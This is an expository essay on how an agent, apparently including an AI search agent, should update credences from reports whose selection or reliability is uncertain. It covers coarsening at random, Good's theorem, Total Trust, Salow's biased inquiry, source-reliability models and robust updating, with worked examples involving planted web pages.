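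With three reports, the condition can hold only in special cases. In one such case, exactly two of the reports are true in every state, and each report is made with probability 1/2 when it is true. This happens in a variant of Monty Hall where the host opens one of the two goat doors at random *before* the contestant picks. The possible reports are "not door 1", "not door 2" and "not door 3", and the contestant can safely condition on the one she sees.

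In general, each combination of reports that can be true together gives one equation, and each report adds one unknown. With n reports there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so the equations often have no solution. The prior matters only because it determines which combinations have positive probability.

Grünwald and Halpern also describe how such sources could arise. In the simplest procedure, the source picks a partition without regard to the state of the world, then reports whichever cell is true. A search engine does this if it picks an audit at random and then shows its result. The equations for the two audits show that every engine that coarsens at random must choose which audit to show without regard to the results, although it may favour one audit over the other.

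This procedure doesn't produce every source that coarsens at random. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a fuller version produces all of them and no others. In that version, the source can discard a true cell and start again, provided that the overall probability of discarding is the same in every state. For example, the host who opens a door before the contestant picks could choose a door at random and choose again if the car is behind it.

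An agent usually can't tell from its inputs alone whether a source coarsens at random. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, when there are finitely many possible reports, any pattern of frequencies among them is compatible with coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern add that the only compatible explanations may assign probability 0 to states the agent considers possible. They illustrate the practical difficulty with a drug trial in which some patients drop out. If the drug affects the dropouts the same way as the other patients, the researchers can ignore the missing data. But they can't tell from the data they have whether it does, and in one real trial the physicians thought the effects were very different. A search agent could do better by testing the search engine on questions whose answers it already knows.

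Conditioning on content is attractive because it requires fewer probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a computer that receives statements about which of 100 people have a disease. There are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the world, and modelling the source would also require probabilities for what the computer might hear in each one. They nonetheless conclude that leaving out the source's behaviour is likely to give highly misleading answers.

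### When reading is better than not reading

An agent that can't work out how its source selects reports might settle for a rule that is better than ignoring them. Conditioning on their content only sometimes meets this standard, and whether it does can depend on how the agent measures accuracy.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of three depots, and an agent looks it up with a tracking tool. The tool returns "depot 1 or 2" if the parcel is in depot 1, "depot 2" if it is in depot 2, and "depot 2 or 3" if it is in depot 3. Every report is true. Each report is also returned for only one location, so an agent that conditions on receiving that report always finds the parcel.

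An agent that conditions on the content has a credence in depot 2 of 1/2, 1 and 1/2 in the three states. Its credence started at 1/3, so it rises whatever happens. The expected Brier score for "the parcel is in depot 2" nonetheless improves:

- without the tool: (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 0.222
- with the tool: (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.167

Without the tool, the agent would decline a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the parcel is in depot 2, because its credence is 1/3. With the tool, its credence is at least 1/2, so it always accepts. The parcel is in depot 2 only a third of the time, so the agent loses 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117 on average.

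The Brier score can improve even though the bet loses money, because the score covers bets at every price. Compared with someone who knows where the parcel is, an agent that declines a winning bet misses a gain of 1 minus the price, and an agent that accepts a losing bet loses the price. The average of these losses over all prices between 0 and 1 is half the Brier score.

At prices below 1/3, the agent accepts the bet with or without the tool. At prices between 1/3 and 1/2, the tool makes it accept in all three states, and it loses on average. At prices above 1/2, it accepts only after the report "depot 2" and always wins. The Brier score weights all prices equally, and over the whole range the gains are larger than the losses.

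This result can reverse under a score that gives more weight to prices between 0.40 and 0.50, such as the Brier score plus the agent's average betting loss over that range. The total is 0.222 + 0.183 = 0.406 without the tool and 0.167 + 0.300 = 0.467 with it, so by this score reading the tool makes the agent less accurate. The new score is still strictly proper, because the Brier part gives the agent a reason to report its own credence and the betting part never gives it a reason to report anything else. So whether this agent should expect the tool to improve its accuracy depends on which strictly proper score it uses.

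### Good's theorem and overlapping reports

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if the possible reports form a partition, free information never has negative expected value for an agent that conditionalises and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. "Free" means that getting the information costs nothing and does not change the options.

For the proof, let o* be the option that looks best before the agent reads anything, and let EU stand for expected utility. After learning Eᵢ, the agent picks the option that is best given Eᵢ, which must be at least as good given Eᵢ as o* is. Averaging over the cells,

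Σᵢ p(Eᵢ) × EU(best option given Eᵢ | Eᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ p(Eᵢ) × EU(o* | Eᵢ) = EU(o*)

The left-hand side is the value of reading before choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The final equality holds because each state is in exactly one cell.

The tracking tool's reports overlap. Depending on the report, the agent calculates that the bet at 0.45 is worth 0.05, 0.55 or 0.05, which averages 0.217. Its real expected value is −0.117. Each purchase looks profitable by the agent's credences at the time, but the average is too high because the agent counts depot 2 as possible under all three reports.

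The economist John Geanakoplos extended Good's result in 1989. According to Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, he was effectively the first to study whether information can keep its value for an agent that may be unsure what its own evidence is. His setting fits an agent that conditions a single prior on the content of a report, where the state of the world determines which report it gets. Three conditions are enough to preserve Good's conclusion:

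- Every report is true when the agent gets it.
- If a report leaves a state open, the report that the agent would get in that state is at least as specific.
- Any two possible reports either exclude each other or are nested, so that one entails the other.

The proof starts with the most specific reports and moves to broader ones. By the second condition, every state that a report E leaves open produces either E or a more specific report. By the third, the broadest of these more specific reports don't overlap. Suppose we have shown that, within each of them, the agent does at least as well on average as it would with any fixed option. In the rest of E, the agent picks the option that is best given E, and within the more specific reports it does at least as well as it would with that option. So across all of E, it does at least as well as it would with any fixed option. The broadest reports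 of all form a partition, so the same is true overall.

Suppose a reference page reads "1931" if a bridge opened in 1931 and "the 1930s" if it opened in another year of that decade. The reports overlap, but they are nested. An agent that conditions on "the 1930s" fails to rule out 1931, but it can still expect to do at least as well as it would without reading the page. The tracking tool meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since "depot 1 or 2" and "depot 2 or 3" overlap without either entailing the other.

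### When to defer to later credences

Dorst and colleagues study the more general problem of when a set of credences is worth deferring to. They propose that an agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would rather have the decision made with the expert's credences than with its own. They call this condition Value. The expert can be the agent itself after reading, in which case Value means that the agent expects reading to help, or at least not hurt, any decision it has to make.

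The traditional test for deference is Reflection. An agent passes if, supposing the expert has certain credences, it would adopt them. This test is too strong here because it fails for a page that can only help. If the agent supposes it will end up with the credences that follow from reading "the 1930s", it can infer that the bridge did not open in 1931, but those credences leave 1931 open.

A popular replacement, New Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the credences the expert would have after also learning its own credences. The tracking tool passes this test, because an agent that learned it had credences of 1/2 in depots 1 and 2 could work out that the parcel was in depot 1. The tool still loses the bet at 0.45, so New Reflection is too weak.

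Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a principle between the two, called Total Trust. An estimate of a quantity is its average over the states, weighted by credence. Total Trust requires that, for any quantity and any threshold t, the agent's own estimate be at least t on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t. If the quantity is 1 when the parcel is in depot 2 and 0 otherwise, an estimate of it is a credence that the parcel is there. The agent is certain that its later credence in depot 2 will be at least 1/2, but on that supposition its present credence is still 1/3, so Total Trust fails.

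They also show that any failure of Value exposes the agent to a sure loss if someone offers it one decision before it reads and another afterwards. In the parcel case, the agent's credence in depot 2 is 1/3 before it uses the tool, so it would sell a bet on depot 2 for 0.40. It would then buy the bet back for 0.45 whatever the tool returned, and so lose 0.05 in every state.

A theorem that Levinstein published in 2019 connects the trust test to accuracy. For a single proposition, the agent passes the test at every threshold if and only if it expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself on every continuous strictly proper score that rewards credences for being closer to the truth. The tracking tool fails the test for "depot 2", so the agent must expect the tool to be less accurate than itself on at least one such score. The score weighted towards prices near 0.45 is an example.

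Testing propositions one at a time is not enough. In *Evidence*, Dorst proposed a principle called Trust, which covers propositions and conditional credences, and conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. He and his co-authors refute this with an example in which the agent assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three states and satisfies Trust. The agent can choose between an option worth 29, −3 or −13 in the three states and one that is always worth 0. The first option has an expected value of −0.26 by the agent's own credences, but at least 0.3 by each of the three sets of credences the expert might have, so the expert always takes it.

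The accuracy result therefore needs scores for estimates of quantities as well as for credences in propositions. Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if it expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself on all such scores. It is easy to show that total trust implies this expectation, because choosing an estimate is a decision with accuracy as the payoff. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the full result, using Jason Konek's definition of a score for a whole set of estimates taken together. An agent that cares about only one score, such as the Brier score, can still expect to benefit from a source it does not totally trust.

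### Salow's objection

The tracking tool also raises the agent's credence in depot 2 whatever it returns, and the agent could have predicted this. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that no genuine evidence can work like this. He imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do, and asks whether he could set up an inquiry that he expects to favour that conclusion. He counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if, on the inquirer's present evidence, it will on average increase the evidential support for that claim.

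Salow denies that people can do this by reading one-sided sources. A juror who has heard only the prosecution knows that it selected the most incriminating facts. If those facts are no worse than she expected, they shouldn't make her more confident of guilt. Similarly, someone who reads a creationist book and finds the arguments weaker than expected may end up with better evidence for evolution. People often fail to correct for selection, so reading one-sided sources may well change their beliefs, but it does so by exploiting a mistake in how they handle evidence.

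Salow finds that the trick would work if evidence could have the structure some externalists accept. On their view, someone who looks at a red wall in good conditions gets conclusive evidence that it is red. If the wall is white but lit by a red lamp, she learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that she has learned less.

Salow therefore asks a friend, who knows whether he is popular, to set up a wall and a birdsong. If he is popular, both are genuine. If he isn't, the friend tosses a coin to decide which one to fake. If both are genuine, he gets conclusive evidence that he is popular. If the wall is fake, he learns from the real bird that the friend did not fake the song, which rules out one of the two ways of being unpopular. If the song is fake, the real wall rules out the other. This has the same structure as the three depots, with popularity in place of depot 2. He knows in advance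 that his evidence will support his popularity more strongly, whether or not he is popular. Salow thinks it obvious that nobody could learn anything about their popularity this way.

Salow makes a similar point with Williamson's clock, where a viewer can only roughly tell the position of the hand. The friend sets the hand to 53 if Salow is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. Suppose Salow can rule out only positions more than one minute from the true one. If the hand is at 53, he learns nothing new. If it is at 52 or 54, he rules out the other, which is one of the two positions that would mean he is unpopular. So looking at the clock makes him more confident that he is popular only when he is unpopular.

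These inquiries affect accuracy quite differently. The table assumes a prior credence of 1/2 in popularity for the single wall and the clock, and equal credences in the three states for the wall and birdsong.

| Inquiry | Prior credence in popularity | Average later credence | Brier score without the inquiry | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
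| Wall and birdsong | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Clock | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.250 | 0.347 |

The wall alone meets all three conditions for Good's conclusion, so looking at it can't make Salow's decisions worse on average, even though he can predict which way his credence will move. So his objection to biased inquiries is not simply that they make people less accurate. They do make people less accurate in the clock case, where the second condition fails because at 52 the viewer leaves 53 open, although he would learn less at 53.

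Salow concludes that evidence always satisfies an access principle, which says that an agent's evidence entails whether or not any given proposition is part of it. He proves that this principle rules out biased inquiry if all evidence is true and the agent forgets nothing and knows what each body of evidence supports. Conversely, any violation of the principle contains the structure of either the wall or the clock, so someone could use it to set up a biased inquiry. He admits that the principle is radical. A rational person can be mistaken about ordinary matters, and if only truths can be evidence, she may not notice that a mistaken belief is not part of her evidence.

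The objection has more force against an agent that conditions on what pages say, because such an agent can be exploited without any unusual theory of perception. It can choose between search engines, and its average later credence depends on which one it chooses. For the library with two audits, the prior credence in two passes is 0.25. Conditioning on the content gives an average later credence of 0.375 with the engine that prefers passes and 0.125 with the one that prefers failures.

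An agent can push its credence in any hypothesis H close to 1 by conditioning on the output of a program that has no information about H. The program tosses a coin and, without showing the result, returns the sentence "H or heads" if it lands heads and "H or tails" if it lands tails. The sentence is always true. Conditioning on it removes half of the probability that H is false and none of the probability that H is true, so the odds on H double. A credence of 0.1 reaches 0.99 after ten runs.

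If the agent conditions on receipt, its credence stays at 0.1, because it was as likely to get "H or heads" if H is true as if H is false. In general, the average of its posteriors over all possible receipts, weighted by the probability of each receipt, equals its prior, so the agent can't expect any choice of source to raise or lower its credence on average.

Salow objects to changing the update rule to block biased inquiries, and Gallow's work on agents that may misread their inputs also has to address this objection. If the evidence in the wall-and-birdsong case is what externalists take it to be, a rule that blocks the rise in confidence must sometimes forbid an agent from becoming more confident of a claim even when the agent is certain that its total evidence now supports that claim more. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the content of the input is the total evidence.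 But it is hard to see it as a problem in the coin-tossing program case, where the agent knew before the toss that it would receive a sentence favouring H.

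## Learning how reliable a source is while learning from it

In the examples so far, the agent knew how often its source would return each output in each state. For instance, it knew how often people plant pages about unsafe libraries and which audits the search engine tends to return. An agent that opens an unfamiliar web page rarely knows this, but it may be able to list some ways the page could have come about and give each a credence. It can then condition, as before, on having received the page, using states that specify both whether the claim is true and what kind of source made it.

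### Updating on the claim and the source together

Suppose an agent finds a page saying that a software library is safe. The agent's prior credence in this claim, H, is 0.5. It has a credence of 0.8 that the source is ordinary, meaning honest and right 90% of the time, and 0.2 that the source is planted, meaning that somebody put the page up to persuade readers of H and would have done so whether or not H was true. The agent treats whether the source is planted as independent of H.

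There are four combinations. For each one, the agent multiplies its prior by the probability of the message, then divides by the total.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of the message "H" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source ordinary | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| H true, source planted | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| H false, source ordinary | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| H false, source planted | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

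The products add up to 0.60. Adding the posteriors for the two combinations where H is true gives 0.77, and adding those where the source is planted gives 0.33. The same calculation in formulas is

p("H" | H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92

p("H" | not H) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

p(H | "H") = (0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.77

p(planted | "H") = (0.2 × 1) / 0.60 = 0.33

The message is 0.92 / 0.28, or about 3.3, times as probable if H is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio would be 9 if the agent were sure the source was ordinary. A page saying the library is *unsafe* would be stronger evidence, because only an ordinary source would produce it. The agent's credence in H would drop to 0.1, and its credence that the source was planted to 0.

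Now suppose the page makes a claim that the agent thought improbable, for example that a supplier has changed its bank account. If the prior in H is 0.05, the message has a probability of 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.312, and

p(H | "H") = 0.046 / 0.312 = 0.15

p(planted | "H") = 0.2 / 0.312 = 0.64

The likelihood ratio for H is still 3.3, but the agent's credence in H started so low that it remains low. A surprising message like this one mostly lowers the agent's trust in the source, because an ordinary source would make the claim only 14% of the time, whereas a planted one always would.

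This does not apply to every improbable message. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points out that a witness loses no credibility by reporting an outcome that was improbable only because it was specific. Each number in a lottery with a million tickets has a prior probability of one in a million of winning, but a careless newspaper that prints a random number is no more likely to print the one the reader sees than a careful newspaper is. The reader's trust in the newspaper therefore stays the same, and her credence in the number rises from one in a million to roughly her credence that the newspaper is careful. She should be more suspicious if the editor holds the winning ticket, because a dishonest newspaper would be more likely than an honest one to print that number.

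The joint update also works when H and planting are dependent. People who distribute unsafe libraries have more reason to plant pages, so the agent might put the probability of planting at 0.1 if the library is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. The message "H" then has probability 0.91 if H is true and 0.37 if H is false, and the agent's credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.71 instead of 0.77.

### Several pages that agree

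Suppose the agent finds three pages that all assert H. How much they should move its credence depends on how they are related.

If each page has its own source, and each source has a separate 0.2 chance of being planted, the probabilities multiply:

p(H | three pages) = 0.92³ / (0.92³ + 0.28³) = 0.97

If two of the pages copy the third, they were certain to repeat its claim whether or not it was true. Their agreement multiplies both likelihoods by 1, so the agent's credence stays at 0.77.

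A third possibility is that one party planted all three pages. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.2 in this and 0.8 that the pages come from three ordinary sources that make mistakes independently. Then

p(three pages | H) = 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 = 0.783

p(three pages | not H) = 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 = 0.201

p(H | three pages) = 0.783 / (0.783 + 0.201) = 0.80

(The equal priors cancel in these formulas.) The differences are larger if H was improbable to begin with:

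| How the three pages are related | Credence in H from a prior of 0.5 | Credence in H from a prior of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Two copy the other | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| One party may have planted all three | 0.80 | 0.17 |

When one party may have planted every page, more agreement can lower the agent's credence in H. Starting from 0.5, that credence is 0.77 after one page asserts H and 0.80 after two, but only 0.71 after ten. Ten ordinary sources that are each right 90% of the time would all assert a true H only about a third of the time, whereas a party that planted all ten would make sure they agreed. After ten pages, the agent's credence that they were planted is 0.59. As the number of agreeing pages grows, that credence approaches 1 and the credence in H falls back toward 0.5.

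McGrew notes that agreement between independent sources can restore credibility that a witness lost by reporting something improbable. In the example with a prior of 0.05, the agent's credence that a given page is planted rises from 0.2 to 0.64 if it reads that page alone, but only to 0.39 if two other independent pages agree with it. An agent can't tell whether pages are independent by counting them, so it needs some record of where its text came from.

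### Bovens and Hartmann's model

The best-known model of this kind is by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), they ask how much a positive report should raise confidence in a hypothesis if the instrument may not work. They later applied the model to witnesses. It makes two strong simplifications: a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. The model represents partial reliability only through the agent's credence r that the source is reliable.

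The report is about a test consequence, which has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false. If h is the prior in the hypothesis, its posterior after a positive report is

h(pr + a(1 − r)) / ((hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r))

With h, r and a all at 1/2, p at 3/4 and q at 1/4, the posterior is 5/8. If the source reports directly on the hypothesis, p is 1 and q is 0, and the formulas become

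p(H | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

p(reliable | report) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

A positive report therefore raises trust in the source only if h is greater than a, that is, only if the agent's prior probability for H was higher than the probability that a randomiser would assert H. A planted source is an unreliable source that is certain to assert H, so a equals 1. Since h can't exceed 1, a report of H never raises trust when the alternative to a reliable source is a planted one.

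In the model, two positive reports from one source can support a hypothesis more than two from independent sources. Suppose h is 1/2. If r and a are also 1/2, the agent's credence in H rises to 0.83 with one source and 0.90 with two, which fits the common view that varied evidence is better. But if r is 0.1 and a is 0.2, it rises to 0.79 with one source and only 0.71 with two. A randomiser with a at 0.2 gives two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two from the same source are good evidence that it isn't a randomiser. With separate sources, the agent has to become convinced of this for each one. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) had already pointed out that a hypothesis can gain more from one instrument than from several.

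*Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, covers "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one. Suppose two pages give the same answer to a question. Each is reliable with probability 1/2, and an unreliable page gives one of the possible answers at random. With two possible answers, the agent's credence in that answer is 0.75 after one page and 0.90 after both. With a hundred possible answers, it is 0.51 after one page and 0.99 after both, because two unreliable pages would rarely give the same answer.

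Assuming that reliable sources never err causes a problem when a source contradicts itself. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, consider a source that asserts a hypothesis, denies it and then asserts it again. Since a reliable source could not have done this, the agent becomes certain that the source is a randomiser, and its credence in the hypothesis returns to the prior. That seems much too strong a reaction to one typing error on a web page. The planted-page example avoids this problem because its ordinary source is right only 90% of the time.

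### Sources that are systematically misleading

A randomiser tells the agent nothing, but a source that reliably says the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one, provided the agent knows what it is dealing with. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model has no such source. Erik Olsson's model from 2011 does. The agent in it has a probability distribution over x, the source's chance of being right. An x of 1 means that the source is always right, 0.5 means that it is a randomiser, and 0 means that it is always wrong. If M is the average of this distribution, a report that H is true changes the agent's credence from h to

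Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

The report raises the agent's credence in H when M is above 0.5, lowers it when M is below 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when M is exactly 0.5. Two agents who disagree about how reliable a source is can therefore update in opposite directions on the same report. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that differences in initial trust can drive agents' beliefs apart even if their prior views about the hypothesis do not affect how they process the evidence.

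Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare several ways of modelling unreliability. In François Claveau's model, an unreliable source always gives a positive report, like the planted page. In their own model, an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones, and even a reliable source makes random errors. Like Bovens and Hartmann, they find cases where a second report confirms less if it comes from an independent source than if it comes from the same one, but for a different reason. They conclude that the value of evidence always depends on assumptions about how it was produced.

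Olsson's single number x can't describe a biased source, which may be good at recognising true claims and bad at recognising false ones. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) instead give each source two accuracies, one for true claims and one for false ones. In their experiment, people judged which of two policies, blue or green, was better, after seeing how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue. At one station, each expert endorsed blue with probability 0.9 if blue was better and 0.5 if green was. If three of the five endorse blue, a viewer who knows these probabilities should have a credence of only 0.19 that blue is better, because more of the experts would usually endorse blue if it were.

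### Agents that judge sources by agreement with their own beliefs

In 2018 Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow simulated agents that use Olsson's model in the way Olsson had used it, one report at a time. After each report, the agent updates its credence in H by the formula above. It also reweights each possible accuracy x in proportion to

xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)

which is the probability it would have given to the report if it had known that the source's accuracy was x. Reports that fit the agent's current beliefs raise its trust, and reports that conflict with them lower it. It then stores its new credence and its new trust separately, and treats them as independent when the next report arrives.

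Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source, each asserting or denying a single hypothesis. The source's true accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and so did the base rate, the frequency with which the hypothesis was true. The simulation ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. The agents' initial trust averaged 2/3. For comparison, other agents kept their trust fixed at about 2/3. Merdes and colleagues later added agents using a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that takes one report at a time, and measured every agent's accuracy by the Brier score.

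When the agents started with a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis, learning about the source made almost no difference, and all three kinds of agent were about equally accurate on average. None coped with sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent such sources. An agent that starts with mild trust and hears the same falsehood repeatedly comes to believe it, and then treats each repetition as evidence that the source is reliable. Starting out neutral would not fix this, because an agent whose average trust is exactly 0.5 would learn nothing from the source.

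The researchers then gave the agents the true base rate as their prior. When the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false, the Olsson agents' trust now came close to the source's real accuracy. They handled misleading sources noticeably better than the other agents did, though they still made large errors in many conditions. But with reliable sources and extreme base rates, they did worse than agents with fixed trust, and worse than they had done without knowing the base rate, because they relied so heavily on their prior that they almost ignored the reports.

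For example, suppose the agent's prior in H is 0.05, H is true, and the source says so three times. The agent's average trust in the source falls from 0.67 to 0.52 after the first report and to 0.43 after the second. The agent now expects the source to be wrong more often than right, so the third true report lowers its credence in H.

| Reports that H is true | Fixed trust of 2/3 | Credence and trust stored separately | Joint update |
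|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The last column uses the same prior distribution for the source's accuracy as the separate update, but updates on H and x together.

### How the shortcut departs from the joint update

Storing credence and trust separately discards what the agent has learned about how they are connected. In the planted-page example, suppose all the pages come from one source, which may be planted. After one page asserting H, the agent's credence that the source is planted is 0.33 overall. But it is 0.22 on the supposition that H is true and 0.71 on the supposition that H is false, because an ordinary source would seldom assert a false H. A second assertion would therefore be unsurprising even if H were false. Its probability is 0.92 if H is true and 0.74 if H is false, a likelihood ratio of only 1.24.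 An agent that uses 0.33 in both cases calculates a ratio of 2.33 instead. The error grows with each page:

| Pages from the same source asserting H | Joint update | Credence and trust stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Ten | 0.71 | 0.997 |

The shortcut also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose the source asserts H on one page and denies it on another. A planted source would never deny H, so the source must be ordinary. Its two reports cancel out, and the joint update returns the agent's credence to 0.5 in either order. With the shortcut, the agent ends at 0.5 if it reads the denial first, but at 0.27 if it reads the assertion first. In the second case, the agent has already discounted the assertion when the denial shows that the source is ordinary, and it has no way to restore the assertion's full weight.

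Merdes and colleagues accept that only the joint update is fully rational by Bayesian standards, but they have two objections to it. The practical one is that the agent would have to foresee every report it might get, or else remember all past reports and recalculate from the start each time. This seems to overstate the difficulty. If the reports are independent given the truth about H and the source, the agent can carry forward its credence in each combination of the two, which is four numbers in the planted-page example. Real sources and claims are more complicated, and the joint update could well be impractical for them.

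They also argue that the joint update isn't really a way of learning about reliability. Processing all the reports at once gives the same result as processing them in turn, so in their view the agent's final credence in H depends on its initial trust and not on how it revises that trust along the way. The example with the denial suggests otherwise, since the agent gives the assertion its full weight only because of what it learned about the source from the denial.

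But they are right that initial trust can matter however many reports arrive. Suppose the agent uses Olsson's model with the initial distribution from the simulations, and k of the source's n reports assert H. Under the joint update, the likelihood ratio for H is

(k + 1) / (n − k + 1)

Suppose a source is wrong nine times out of ten. After ten reports, an agent that started at 0.5 and used the joint update has a credence of 0.17 in the truth, compared with 0.004 if its trust had been fixed at 2/3. The joint update limits the error, but even after thousands of reports it would not correct it, and the agent's credence in the truth would settle near 0.1. A true H with a source that is wrong 90% of the time produces the same pattern of reports as a false H with a source that is right 90% of the time. The agent can't use the reports to tell these cases apart, so its credence in each depends on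 its initial trust in the source.

### When nobody can check the source

An agent can estimate how reliable a source is by comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) give the example of a pregnancy test, whose maker can try it on many women and record how often it is right. They point out that this isn't possible for much of what people hear. A claim may concern a single event, such as who killed Kennedy, and a jury usually hears a witness speak about only one case. Someone who can't check a source's record can assume the source is moderately reliable and not revise that estimate, or judge the source by how plausible its claims are.

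The simulations give little reason to prefer judging by plausibility. Hahn and colleagues placed both kinds of agent in social networks of 30, 60 or 90 members, where they received evidence from the world and from each other. Agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as those that did not, but were more likely to polarise, meaning that a group ended up with at least one member almost certain the claim was true and another almost certain it was false. Agents with fixed trust polarised only when they communicated, whereas agents that revised their trust sometimes polarised without communicating. The agents that revised their trust all used the shortcut, so the results are evidence against the shortcut and not against joint updating.

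Partial checks can still help an agent estimate a source's reliability. *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a blood test and a scan for cancer, each with a record of ten patients whose outcomes are known. The blood test had wrongly reported cancer in one of four healthy patients, which gives an estimated false positive rate of 33% after allowing for the small sample. The blood test then reports cancer in a new patient and the scan does not. Before anyone knows which is right, the estimated false positive rate should rise to 37%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, it should rise to 43%. Many of the 225 participants in the experiment instead updated as if they knew that the blood test was right, or did not update.

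Schulz and colleagues likewise say that learning about a source requires feedback or some other knowledge. When feedback was noisy, their participants could still generally tell helpful stations from random and lying ones, but they struggled to detect bias.

Feedback on other claims is useful only if the source is about as reliable on those claims as on the one in question. A fraudster could copy a supplier's real web page and change only the account number. An agent that checked the supplier's address and telephone number would find both correct, even though the account number was false.

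## Updating when the source's behaviour is unknown

To condition on having received an input, an agent needs the probability of receiving that input in each state. It can get these probabilities from a prior over kinds of source, but it may have no basis for the prior. For example, an agent that opens a page on a site it has never seen, or a page that an adversary may have written, might have no reason to set its credence that the page is planted at 0.2 rather than 0.02 or 0.7.

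An agent that guesses wrongly how a source behaves can end up less accurate than if it had ignored the source. Suppose a site labels every software library either "safe" or "unsafe", and the agent's prior credence that a certain library is safe is 0.5. The agent assumes that the labels are right 90% of the time, so its credence moves to 0.9 or 0.1, and it expects a Brier score of 0.09. But people have manipulated the site, which now labels only 60% of safe libraries "safe", along with 50% of unsafe ones. The agent's average score is 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by ignoring the labels. Schoenfield's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem is about expected accuracy calculated from the agent's own prior.

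### Updating as a game

An agent could instead look for a rule that does tolerably well however the source behaves. In *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues treat this as a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent knows the prior over the states and the list of possible reports, and it picks a rule that sets its credences in the states after each report. The opponent picks the selection mechanism, and can choose freely among the reports that are true in each state but can't give a false one. The opponent tries to maximise the agent's expected inaccuracy, and the agent looks for the rule whose worst-case expected inaccuracy is lowest.

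In the first example, an opponent rolls a fair die out of sight and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. The opponent must give the first report after a one or a two and the second after a five or a six, but can choose either after a three or a four.

If the agent hears {1, 2, 3, 4} and conditions on the content, its credence in three becomes 1/4. But suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two reports whenever both are true. The probability of hearing {1, 2, 3, 4} is then 1/2, and the probability that the outcome is three and the agent hears this report is 1/12. The right credence is therefore 1/6 in three and 1/3 in one.

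These turn out to be the worst-case credences as well, for an agent that uses the logarithmic score (minus the natural logarithm of the credence in the true state, so lower is better). To derive them, consider rules that give three and four a credence of x each after either report and split the rest equally between the other two faces. Such a rule gets the same score for a three whichever report the opponent chooses, so the opponent can't affect its expected score, which is

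(2/3) × −ln((1 − 2x)/2) + (1/3) × −ln(x)

This is lowest when 4x = 1 − 2x, which gives x = 1/6 and a score of 1.330. No other rule has a better worst case. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, these credences are the true posteriors, so by strict propriety any other rule has an expected score above 1.330.

| What the opponent does after a three or a four | Conditioning on the content | Worst-case rule | Conditioning on receipt, mechanism known |
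|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 1.386 | 1.330 | 1.330 |
| Always reports {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1.386 | 1.330 | 1.155 |

The worst-case rule does better than conditioning on the report's content, no matter what the opponent does. Conditioning on the content gives "three or four" a credence of 1/2 after either report, although the die lands on one of those numbers only a third of the time.

The last column shows what the agent loses by not knowing the mechanism. The agent could try to avoid this loss by guessing how the opponent chooses its reports. But if it assumes that the opponent always reports {1, 2, 3, 4} after a three or a four, it will give three a credence of 0 when it hears {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the die did land three, the agent's logarithmic score is infinite.

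### What the solution looks like

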